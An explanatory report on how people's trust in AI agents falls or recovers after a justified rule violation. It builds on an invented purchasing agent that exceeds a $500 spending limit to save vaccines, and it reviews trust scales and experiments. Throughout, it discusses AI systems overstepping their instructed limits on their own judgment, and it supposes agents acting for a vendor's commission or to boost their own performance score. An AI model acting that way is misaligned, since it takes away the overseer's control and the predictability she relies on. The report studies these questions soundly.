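# How trust in AI systems recovers or collapses after a justified rule violation

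## What is a justified rule violation, and what is trust in a machine?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. They work under instructions such as spending limits, access rights, agreed plans and direct orders. Occasionally an instruction is wrong for the situation and the agent breaks it, sometimes rightly. The person who relies on the agent then has to decide how much to rely on it in future, and that decision doesn't depend only on whether the agent did the right thing. Psychologists, roboticists and management researchers have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly in cases where machines make mistakes or people let each other down. Few experiments test a machine that breaks a rule for a good reason, so most conclusions about that case have to be drawn from research on related cases.

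### The purchasing agent

In an invented example, a small clinic uses a purchasing agent, a program that orders and pays for supplies. The practice manager has told it never to spend more than $500 without her approval. At 2 a.m. the sensor in the vaccine fridge shows the temperature climbing. The agent asks for approval of an emergency repair, gets no answer, and pays a technician $620. By morning the fridge is cold and the vaccines are usable.

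A rule violation is any act or omission by a system that goes against an instruction, a standing rule or an agreed plan. The payment is a violation, and it is also a deviation, because the agent did something the manager had forbidden. A refusal is a violation by not acting. For example, the manager, half awake, might have ordered the agent to cut power to the fridge to stop the alarm, and the agent might have declined. She could still have pulled the plug herself. A refusal often leaves the human able to do the task, whereas the clinic may never get its $620 back.

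A rule violation is justified if there was a good reason for it, given what the system could know at the time, and if the person who set the rule would accept it if fully informed. Small changes to the story would disqualify the payment. If the agent had misread the limit as $5,000, the payment would be an error, even if things turned out well. If a $90 part would have fixed the problem, and the agent called the technician because the company that sells the agent earns a commission on call-outs, the act would be selfish, because it would serve the vendor at the clinic's expense. If the sensor was broken, and the agent could have read a second thermometer that showed a steady four degrees, the agent would have believed the violation was justified when it was not.

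Philosophers disagree about mistakes of this last sort. In Bernard Williams's standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that his reasonable but false belief gives him one. The definition above is closer to the perspectivist view, but it depends on what the system could have known, which may be more than it took into account. The agent's violation is therefore justified if it had nothing to check the faulty sensor against, even though the clinic paid $620 to repair a working fridge, but not if it could have checked a second thermometer.

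### Constructive disobedience

Constructive disobedience means disobeying an order so as to follow a higher rule or do what the person giving the order really wanted. Many researchers call it intelligent disobedience, a term from guide-dog training. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, describes how this works at a kerb. The handler listens to the traffic and commands "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn on a red light or run it. If one is coming, the dog does not move until the way is clear.

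The handler can hear traffic but cannot see the one car that runs the light. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes the same gap in knowledge between a remotely operated robot and its operator, who may be unaware of an obstacle that the robot detects. At the clinic, the agent had a temperature reading and the manager was asleep. The reason to disobey can disappear once the human has the missing information. For example, a guide dog that stops at the top of a staircase will go down once the handler gives a separate command, which signals that the handler knows the stairs are there. But the manager may also know something the agent has no record of, such as that the vaccines in that fridge expired yesterday.

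The guide dog is an easier case than most because its handler knows before the first walk that the dog will sometimes disobey, and wants it to. The clinic's manager had not agreed to anything like that. The dog also only refuses to move at the kerb. Mirsky ranks disobedience by how much autonomy it takes, placing that refusal below a dog pulling its handler around an obstacle, and both well below a warehouse robot that breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. The $620 payment looks more like the warehouse robot's action. Mirsky warns that disobedience that goes against human intuition may erode trust even when the outcome is good, but argues this without testing it.

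A machine can have grounds for disobeying other than protecting the person who gave the order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses ten examples, including a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, a robot taxi that refuses an illegal U-turn on an empty street, an assistant that declines to send phishing emails, and a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor. The paper calls grounds objective when the evidence shows that complying would be dangerous or impossible, normative when they are based on, for example, law or ethics, and practical when they are based on considerations such as the schedule.

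Whether a violation seems justified depends on who is judging. The person who ordered the phishing emails is unlikely to call the refusal justified. At the clinic, the nurse who opens the fridge at seven finds usable vaccines and has little to complain about. The manager, who wrote the rule, perhaps after an earlier overspend, may approve of the repair and still be alarmed by it. The clinic's accountant, who wasn't involved, may think that no program should ever pay past its limit. The definition relies on the judgment the rule's author would make if she were fully informed. But the actual manager wakes up to a bank alert for $620, and until she learns more, she can't tell whether it came from a justified violation or a malfunction.

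### Explanation, justification and excuse

What she learns will depend partly on what the agent tells her. It could give a causal explanation, saying what led it to act: "The fridge passed 8°C at 1:50, two requests for approval got no reply, and the emergency routine placed the order." It could give a justification, saying why the act was right by appeal to a norm or value: "The limit is there to protect the clinic, and saving the vaccines protected it better than keeping to the limit." Or it could give an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but denying full responsibility: "I should not have paid without approval, but the approval line was down and I had no way to reach you."

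The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a similar line between the last two. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1961), a justification denies that the act was wrong, and an excuse denies that the agent was responsible for it. The sociologists Scott and Lyman, quoted in Poulson (2017), likewise say that a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. *Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence*, Felson and Ribner's study of 226 men in New York prisons for assault or homicide, sets a stricter test, under which an excuse must deny having caused the event at all. The agent's excuse fails that test because it admits to placing the order. Austin's wider sense suits software better, because a payment log will usually show who paid.

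An agent that justifies the payment implies that it would do the same again in the same circumstances, while one that excuses it implies that it would have waited if the approval line had been working. A justification also requires more proof than an excuse. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that it must show both why the machine made its decision and why another decision would not have been possible. The manager could fairly ask why the agent did not find a cheaper technician, or call the nurse on duty to have the vaccines moved.

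A true explanation of what caused an act can differ from a sound justification for it. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, on which the agent acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers may have passed it because some of them own shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The entry also distinguishes explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona over her supposed infidelity, which is his motivating reason. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, but nothing justifies it.

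For a program, "the reason that moved it" is shorthand for whatever in its processing produced the act. Suppose the purchasing agent paid for the repair because open alarms lower its performance score and the repair would close one. The threat to the vaccines would still be an excellent reason to spend $620, but it would not be what led the agent to spend it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that this hardly matters when judging an algorithm's decisions. They compare the task to that of an appeal judge, who reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what private leaning may have produced them, except in extreme cases such as bribery. They also argue that trust does not require understanding. Patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works, and a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs would lose trust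 if people could see that it gave lower priority to anyone with a red sports car. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if no one can explain it.

That is persuasive for the single decision at 2 a.m., since the vaccines are safe either way, but less so for the next decision. An agent that pays in order to close alarms will pay just as readily when the fridge is empty. The reliability requirement is meant to rule out such an agent, but one emergency that went well is weak evidence of reliability. Even after the manager is satisfied that the payment was right, she has a practical reason to care why the agent made it.

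### Trust and its three grounds

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Trust in a machine is then a willingness to depend on it when it could let the user down.

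Trusting a system means more than finding it predictable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger": everyone can predict the reaction, so nobody risks bringing bad news. Trust also differs from cooperation, because people will work with someone they distrust if a strong enough control is in place. The $500 limit was such a control, letting the manager use the agent without trusting it with a larger sum. The repair showed that the limit held only as long as the agent kept to it, so she had been depending on the agent's judgement all along.

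Mayer and colleagues were writing about trust in people, and their definition covers only a party that the truster sees as acting with volition. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines and changed it slightly. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two definitions by proposing that people weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive, which leaves them willing or unwilling to depend on the system. The manager can call the agent trustworthy and still cut its limit to $200 the same afternoon, so studies that measure opinions may get different results from studies that measure behaviour.

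Mayer and colleagues argue that trust in a person rests on three grounds, and Lee and See match each one to a kind of information about a machine.

| Ground | In a person | Counterpart in automation | After the $620 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skills that bring results in a particular domain | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Probably higher: the agent caught the fault and got it fixed |
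| Integrity | Keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable | Process: whether its way of working suits the situation and makes sense to the user | Probably lower at first: the limit did not hold |
| Benevolence | Wanting to do the truster good, profit aside | Purpose: what its designers built it for | Higher if the manager thinks the payment was for the clinic's sake, lower if she suspects the vendor |

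The grounds are related, but each can change without the others, so a single payment can raise the manager's opinion of the agent's ability and lower her opinion of its integrity. Integrity is the hardest to judge. For Mayer and colleagues, it requires principles the truster accepts as well as consistency in following them. A party that pursues profit at any cost is consistent but doesn't qualify unless the truster shares that principle. If the manager comes to think that the agent puts patients before the budget, and she agrees with that order, the overspend could raise her opinion of its integrity. It will not if the principle she cares about is that spending limits must be kept. Here too, integrity matches Lee and See's "process" only loosely, because a routine that saves the vaccines may suit the situation very well and still break the manager's rule.

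Timing may matter as well. Mayer and colleagues propose, without testing it, that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence matters more as the parties get to know each other. If so, the same payment would probably damage trust in the agent more in its first week than after a year. Lee and See, drawing on studies of trust between people, add that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with one, and that trust based on another party's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. A manager who valued the agent solely because it had never gone over budget has the fewest reasons left to trust it.

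A trust violation is any event that lowers trust, whether or not the system did anything wrong. Trust repair is anything said or done afterwards to restore that trust. The $620 payment is a rule violation whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a trust violation only if it lowers someone's trust.

### Calibrated trust

Such a fall need not be bad. Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy the system is, but people can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust. Its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They cite paper mills as an example of distrust, because some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

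If the manager believed the agent could not spend more than $500, she trusted it too much before the fridge failed, and some loss of confidence is a correction. Ideally, she would become more confident in the agent's handling of emergencies and less confident that the limit is a hard stop. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions in this way. Losing all trust in the agent would be poor calibration, and so would removing the limit out of gratitude.

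Wisniewski and colleagues point out that an accurate view of the machine is still not enough, because people also have to judge the risk of doing without it. Without the machine, the clinic's fridge would have been warm until the nurse arrived at seven.

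## How are the loss and recovery of trust measured?

A researcher could measure how much trust the clinic's manager lost over the $620 repair, and how much of it came back, by asking her or by watching what she does with the agent. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) found that questionnaires are the dominant method and that researchers usually hand them out once, at the end. A single score can't show a loss or a recovery, and measuring both takes at least three scores: one before the violation, one just after it, and one later.

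### Questionnaires

Four questionnaires matter most for machines that fail or disobey.

| Questionnaire | How people answer | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | Rate 20 words or short phrases from "Not at all" to "Very" | Predictable, competent, has integrity, candid, kind |
| Trust Perception Scale | Estimate what percentage of the time each of 40 descriptions (14 in the short form) will hold | "Follow directions", "Protect people" |
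| Reliance Intention Scale | Agree or disagree with 10 statements, from 1 to 7 | "When the task is hard, I feel like I could depend on the system" |
| Trusting Beliefs scale | Agree or disagree with 11 statements, from 1 to 5 | "My partner would keep its commitments" |

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how the words in the measure were chosen. In one study, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own choosing. Five groups emerged: reliable and competent, which make up performance trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent, which make up moral trust. People using the measure can mark a word "Does Not Fit" if, for example, they think it makes no sense to call a program kind.

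The MDMT could therefore record that the manager thinks the agent is more competent but less reliable than before. People may not separate the dimensions this cleanly, since Malle and Ullman report that scores on the five often correlate above 0.5. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists four reliability words, including "predictable" and "consistent", and an agent that breaks its rule once is likely to score lower on both however good its reason. A low score for "principled" would be ambiguous, because the manager might think that the agent has no principles or that it has the wrong ones.

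Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale penalises disobedience more directly, because any system that disobeys will score lower on the items "Follow directions" and "Perform exactly as instructed". The full version also has items that might offset this, such as "Protect people" and "Make sensible decisions". HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) identifies only 11 of the short form's 14 items, which include both obedience items but neither "Protect people" nor "Make sensible decisions".

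In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) had participants read about two warehouse robots told to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and did it, while the other refused and cited safety regulations. Because the refusal was justified, the study is closer to this report's subject than most experiments are. On the short Trust Perception Scale, which has 14 items rated on an 11-point scale, the refusing robot scored 1.0 point higher on average. But it scored 2.18 points lower on "Perform exactly as instructed" and 1.80 lower on "Follows directions", and these two items lowered its average by almost 0.3 points. Its largest gain, 4.16 points, was on "Provides appropriate information". The obedient robot had provided hardly any information, so part of the refusing robot's lead may be due to its explanation rather than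 its refusal.

The Reliance Intention Scale is closest to the definition of trust as willingness to depend, but it treats the system as a whole, so an average would hide any difference between the manager's trust in the agent for emergencies and for routine orders. Briggs and Wasylyshyn's two robots scored almost the same on the item about wishing for a good way to monitor the system's decisions, so people who preferred the disobedient robot apparently still wanted to monitor it.

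The Trusting Beliefs scale was first used to measure trust in a legal-advice website. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, adapted it for a virtual military partner because it separates ability, benevolence and integrity. Three of its four integrity items concern honesty, and the fourth concerns keeping commitments. An agent that overspent and reported it at once could score well on the honesty items and badly on the commitment item. None of the four concerns whether the user accepts the partner's principles, which integrity also requires. A newer scale, *Mortal vs. Machine*, may suit justified violations better because it measures both ability and "value congruence", which is whether the machine weighs trade-offs as the user would.

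People may also think such questions don't apply to machines. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) studied this problem, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn followed their recommendation to add a "does not fit" option to the scales that lacked one.

### Behaviour

According to Rezaei Khavas, questionnaires have two general faults. People may shade their answers towards what they think the researcher wants, and they report more trust when nothing is at risk than they would act on when something is. Researchers can avoid both faults by recording behaviour, such as whether a person delegates the next task, how often she checks the work, whether she takes control, and how much money she stakes on the result. For example, the manager might leave the next order to the agent, read its log daily instead of monthly, start buying supplies herself, or change the $500 limit.

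Each of these needs interpreting, though. She may keep using the agent because nobody else has time to do the ordering, or cut its limit because the accountant insists, and neither choice would reveal much about her trust.

The few direct comparisons suggest that ratings and behaviour agree only loosely. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) gave 44 participants $50 each. In every round of a game, participants lent between $1 and $13 to a small humanoid robot or a person, who then collected boxes worth money in a virtual maze. In rounds three and four, the partner ran the maze badly, returned less than it had promised, or collected boxes that earned money only for itself. The lender got the same amount back in all three cases.

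Ratings and loans both fell, but the kind of violation affected only the ratings of ability and had no detectable effect on loans. People also kept lending more to the robot than to the human, even though they rated the two about equally. Either measure alone would have missed one of these results. The experiment had six groups of about seven people, so it could easily have missed a real effect on loans. The loans also couldn't measure recovery, because people made the last one before the partner made amends.

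Two self-report measures of trust can give conflicting results. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants relied on a robot partner slightly more often than on a human one (28% against 22% of the time) and rated it higher on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), but they rated the human higher on a simple trust scale. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, so the reversal may be due to chance.

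People can also behave more trustingly than expected. Paul Robinette, an engineer at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, had a robot guide volunteers to a conference room and then staged an emergency. The robot directed them to a back exit rather than the marked doorway they had entered through. All of them followed it, even those it had guided badly earlier. The researchers suspect that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. If so, people who seem to trust a robot again in a crisis may only be complying with it.

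### The drop and the recovery fraction

Two numbers summarise a fall in trust and what follows. The drop is the score before the violation minus the score just after it. The recovery fraction is the share of the drop that later comes back:

recovery fraction = (later score − lowest score) / (first score − lowest score)

The "lowest score" here means the score taken just after the violation, before any attempt at repair. A fraction of 1, or 100%, means trust is back where it started, and 0 means none of the lost trust has returned.

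*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. The robot delivered foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust after each event on a 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale, scored from 0 to 100.

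| Task and moment | After success | After failure | Later | Drop | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, after apology | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 19.5 | 8.6 / 19.5 = 44% |
| Delivery, after a pause to reflect | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.2 | 19.5 | 8.2 / 19.5 = 42% |
| Counting, after apology | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 20.1 | 7.7 / 20.1 = 38% |
| Counting, after a pause to reflect | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 20.1 | 6.9 / 20.1 = 34% |

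The 44% and 38% that Naderi and colleagues report are therefore correct, but they depend on the starting point. Before meeting the robot, the students had rated their trust in it at 65.3. Measured from there, the apology restored 104% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 69% in the counting task. The first apology repaired less than half the damage if the trust gained from one successful delivery counts as trust the robot had to lose, and all of it otherwise.

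The fractions also don't measure the effect of apologising, because every student heard the apology and some of the recovery might have come with time alone. An average over many items combines different aspects of trust. After the failed delivery and the apology, the items on warmth and interaction rose to the high 70s, while those on competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. The version of the scale the students filled in leaves out "follow directions", so it would understate the loss of trust in a robot that had disobeyed rather than failed.

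After each task, the students also said whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar one. The share who said yes fell from 90% after the first failure to 63% after the second. Average trust fell only about four points, from 65.2 at the end of the first task to 61.0 at the end of the second. A small drop in rated trust can evidently accompany a large drop in willingness to delegate, although these students had nothing to lose by saying yes.

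A recovery fraction can also fall below zero. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, a partner led participants into an explosion in a computer game, then explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the danger. Ratings of its benevolence, out of 5, fell from 4.0 before the explosion to 3.2 just after it and 2.7 after the explanation. The fraction is (2.7 − 3.2) / (4.0 − 3.2), or about −63%, which means the further loss after the explanation was more than half the size of the first. Naderi and colleagues found something similar in two small subgroups. Trust fell again after the first apology among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, and it fell after the second among the five with the most positive.

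The recovery fraction, the share of lost trust that is later regained, means little without the size of the drop, since a fraction of 50% could describe recovery from a drop of two points or of forty. It has no meaning when a justified violation leaves trust unchanged or raises it, because there is no loss to recover. A researcher who reported only recovery fractions would therefore have to leave out the people who approved of the violation from the start.

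### Study designs

Written scenarios are cheap and give researchers exact control over what people know. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle spread 798 participants over 32 conditions. But that control can make a justified violation look easier to accept than it would be in real life. Briggs and Wasylyshyn told their readers that the pallet would block an emergency exit, so nobody had to wonder whether the robot was right. The clinic's manager, by contrast, begins with a bank alert. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a related doubt about the MDMT, which its developers tested on people who read sentences about a robot. It may be less reliable for people who interact with one.

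Briggs and Wasylyshyn also compared two robots instead of following one over time. Their 55 participants read about both robots and then rated them. The obedient robot had just blocked a fire exit, so the one that refused could easily be trusted more than that robot and still be trusted less than before it refused. Without a score from before the refusal, a drop in trust cannot be calculated, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn acknowledge that they did not test changes in trust.

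Games that measure trust repeatedly show how it changes. Kox and colleagues measured trust three times in each of two 12-minute missions in a military game, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) tracks it through a firefighting game in which a robot declines to help. Repeated measurement also introduces order effects. The 44 students in the military game trusted their partner less in the second mission, whichever explanation they had heard first. Half the students started with each explanation, which spread this effect evenly, but the second explosion was still less surprising than the first. The students also had to stay close to their partner throughout, so they could not act on any distrust.

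Experiments with live robots make the encounter more realistic, but the stakes can still be small. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023), people played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot that turned mean and then apologised. They stood to lose a chocolate. The researchers had to discard 10 of their 24 participants because of technical problems. Among the remaining 14, moral trust fell after the robot's bad behaviour. Performance trust showed no significant change, but a real fall could have gone undetected in so small a sample. Every participant went through the same five stages in the same order, so the apology always came last, along with a run of good behaviour.

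A student who sees a robot's staged failure in a laboratory, and then gets the same trust questionnaire as ten minutes earlier, may well guess what the experiment is about. Some will answer as they think a person whose trust had been hurt would. Others will stop reading the questions, which is why Malle and Ullman suggest a 10-item version of the MDMT for repeated use.

### An ideal test

A better experiment would put a real purchasing agent into several hundred small offices for a couple of months, with real money in its account. At some point each office would face an apparent emergency that the agent could fix only by going over its spending limit. The emergency would be real in half the offices and, in the rest, a false alarm that the agent could have detected by checking a second sensor. The agent would do one of four things: keep to the limit, break it without explanation, break it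 and give a reason that the manager can't check, or break it and give the same reason with a sensor log that lets her check it.

That makes eight groups. The groups in which the agent obeys are essential because a manager whose vaccines spoiled while the agent waited for approval may also lose trust. Nobody could serve in two groups, since a second violation would no longer be a surprise. Detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups (half a standard deviation) usually takes about 64 people in each, so the test would need around 500 managers. Naderi and colleagues could use just 30 students because they compared each student with himself or herself.

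The managers would fill in a short questionnaire before the emergency, when they learned what the agent had done, after any explanation, and weekly after that. The researchers would report the obedience items separately. They would also record any changes each manager made to the spending limit, how often she opened the log, and which purchases she went back to making herself. Comparing the real emergencies with the false alarms would show whether her trust depended on the quality of the agent's reason or only on whether it gave one.

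## Why can breaking a rule for a good reason cost trust?

The clinic's manager could read the agent's log, agree that the $620 repair was right, and still trust the agent less than she did the day before. Research on how people judge each other offers four explanations. She may hold the agent responsible for a choice it would make again. She may treat one breach as better evidence of its character than months of compliance. She may prefer partners who follow rules without weighing the downsides. Or she may no longer be able to predict what it will do. Psychologists and economists developed all four explanations to describe people, so whether each applies to an AI agent that pays invoices needs checking.

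### Responsibility and blame

*The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) builds on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people explain events. After a bad outcome, people ask whether the cause lay in the other party (locus), whether that party could control it (controllability), and whether it is likely to recur (stability). The more firmly they answer yes, the less trustworthy the party seems.

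Suppose a software fault had made the agent misread its limit. The cause would lie in the agent, but the agent could not have done otherwise, and a patch would stop it happening again. When the agent pays deliberately, the cause also lies in the agent, but the agent could have chosen not to pay, and it may pay again. A good justification makes a repeat seem more likely because it implies that the agent would make the same choice. On this account, a well-reasoned violation can reduce trust more than a bug does.

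The theory is about bad outcomes, though, and this may not have been one. If the manager thinks of the night as the time the agent saved the vaccines, the same three answers count in its favour. She might also attribute what happened to the fridge, or to herself for sleeping through two requests for approval. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) gives the theory some support. Its two experiments supported a model that combines attribution with judgements of fairness, but they tested apologies, compensation and structural change rather than good reasons.

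The psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of blame, unlike attribution theory, has a separate place for the reason behind a deliberate act. The table follows the path described in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, by Voiklis and Malle. Its last row comes from the fuller version in *A Theory of Blame*, by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014).

| Step | What the observer asks | At the clinic |
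|---|---|---|
| Event | Did something happen that breaks a norm? | The bank alert shows a payment above $500 |
| Cause | Did someone bring it about? | The log shows that the agent placed the order |
| Intention | Was it deliberate? | Yes: the agent asked for approval, got no answer and paid |
| Reasons, if deliberate | Does the reason justify the act? | The vaccines would have spoiled |
| Prevention, if not deliberate | Should and could the agent have prevented it? | Relevant only if it had misread the limit |

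The manager therefore considers a justification only after concluding that the agent broke the rule on purpose. The justification can still remove all the blame. An excuse works mainly through the last row, as a claim that the agent could not have prevented what happened.

The order in which people learn of a violation and its reason matters because, as Voiklis and Malle note, a quick moral evaluation sometimes affects later judgements about whether an act was intentional, justified or preventable. The manager sees the bank alert before the temperature log. Voiklis and Malle argue that human communities correct hasty blame by asking accusers for their grounds, and participants in their laboratory's studies objected more to excessive blame than to insufficient blame. But presumably few colleagues would rebuke the manager for blaming a purchasing program unfairly. How much a reason changes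 blame also depends on who hears it. In a 1991 experiment that Voiklis and Malle cite, circuit judges adjusted their blame twice as much as students did in response to mitigating information.

But trust, unlike blame, is about how the agent will handle the next order. Even if the manager doesn't blame the agent for what it did at 2 a.m., she may have learned something that makes her less willing to depend on it.

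### One breach against months of compliance

She may learn more from a single payment than from everything the agent did before. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer, in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979), argued that people assume different things about morality and ability. They expect an honest person almost never to steal, but they expect a thief to pay for most things, since even a thief has ordinary reasons to. One theft therefore reveals much more about someone's honesty than paying at the till does. With ability, a success is more informative than a failure, because a strong chess player can lose to a weak one through tiredness or carelessness, but a weak player can't produce a brilliant game at will.

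At the clinic, both halves of the theory apply to the same payment. Two hundred orders under $500 are little evidence that the agent respects its limit, because an agent with no respect for limits would also have spent $40 on gloves. The first order that tested the limit went over it. But a poor agent would probably have failed to find a technician in the middle of the night. That would explain how one payment can lower her opinion of the agent's integrity while raising her opinion of its ability.

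She will infer that the AI lacks integrity only if she believes a principled agent would not have paid. If she accepts that a conscientious human assistant would also have called the technician, the payment doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones, and she has no reason to think less of the AI's integrity. A good reason, if she believes it, can therefore prevent this inference completely. It has less effect if she values the limit for its own sake.

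### Keeping rules without weighing the costs

A person can also lose trust by seeming to calculate whether to cooperate. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains why with a repeated game. Before each round, one player may look up how strong the temptation to defect is this time. The other player can see whether the partner looked, and can end the relationship. If strong temptations are rare, but a betrayal in one of those rounds would do serious harm, the second player may do best to stay only with a partner who never looks. A partner who always looks might cooperate just as often for years and still be a bad risk, because they could defect when the temptation is strong.

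Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Others saw people who helped this way as more trustworthy, and they did turn out to be more trustworthy.

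This evidence has since weakened. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central finding from each of 26 papers. The finding from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, even though the new sample was larger (1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original). This doesn't settle whether the paper's other results hold, but it makes the link between calculation and distrust less certain than its wide citation suggests.

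A related finding has held up better. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told participants about two people who had considered whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. One approved of pushing, reasoning that saving five lives is better than saving one. The other said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. In one study, 219 participants then imagined playing a trust game with each of them. They said they would hand over 63% of their money to the person who refused to push and 40% to the person who would push, and 80% preferred the refuser as a partner. According to the entry for this paper in FORRT's online atlas of replications, Bostyn and Roets confirmed the main result in 2017.

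Agreement with the refuser doesn't fully explain this. Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves handed over about the same amount to both partners but expected the refuser to return more. Of the few who thought pushing was "not at all wrong", 35% still chose to play with the refuser. The manager could similarly approve of what the agent did but prefer an agent that would not have done it.

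The comparison has limits because the $620 payment did not involve a death. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* tested whether the preference survives changes to the dilemma, such as replacing death with a lesser harm or an action with a failure to act, and found that it does not always. In a Newswise release about the 2016 study, David Pizarro attributed the preference to the respect that following moral rules shows for other people's wishes, not to a simple liking for sticklers. On that reading, a violation reduces trust if it overrides what someone wants, and reduces it much less if it serves her wishes better than the rule did. The manager and the agent might disagree about whether the payment overrode her wishes.

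The model of looking and not looking also fits the agent imperfectly. In the game, the partner checks how much they themselves would lose by cooperating. The agent had nothing of its own to lose and weighed the clinic's money against the clinic's vaccines. Under the model, the agent's calculation is suspicious only if the vendor profits from call-outs or the agent's performance score rises when it closes an alarm.

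### Lost predictability

Even if the manager has no doubts about the agent's motives, she can no longer plan on every order staying within $500. She can assume only that the agent won't exceed the limit without a reason it considers good enough, and she doesn't know what it will count as one. She has to keep more money in the account or check it more often, and either makes the agent less useful. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation about the trolley studies, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same point about people when he said that someone who judges acts by their consequences may, in some circumstances, decide to break the rule in dealing with you.

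*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when it makes sense to punish even violations that look justified. In the model, people decide whether to contribute to a common good. Some face real hardship, which would make contributing wasteful. Opportunists falsely claim hardship, and observers catch only some of them. Under a flexible norm, observers keep trusting anyone who appears to have had a good excuse for not contributing, while under a rigid norm they stop trusting anyone who didn't contribute.

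The flexible norm can last only if enough of the people with plausible excuses are trustworthy. Translated to purchasing agents, that share is

trustworthy share = (E × T) / (E + (1 − E) × F × D)

where E is the share of agents that face a real emergency, T is the share that are trustworthy, F is the share that would overspend without one, and D is the chance that a false emergency passes for a real one. Suppose that E is 10%, T is 70% and F is 20%. If one false emergency in ten passes, 59% of the agents with an apparently justified overspend are trustworthy. If half of them pass, only 37% are. In the model, trusting is worthwhile when this share is at least as large as the cost of trusting divided by the benefit. If the benefit is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%, so the manager should be lenient in the first case and strict in the second. In the full model the difference is larger still,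 because easier excuses also tempt more parties to use them.

Strict enforcement can cause harm, since an agent that expects to lose its job for any overspend will let the vaccines spoil. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They predict that people will be flexible among friends, in families and in close teams, or when a hardship is easy to verify, and rigid among strangers. A manager in her first week with the agent is dealing with a stranger, so a temperature log that the agent can't alter would help her more than a persuasive explanation, because it would make the hardship easier to verify.

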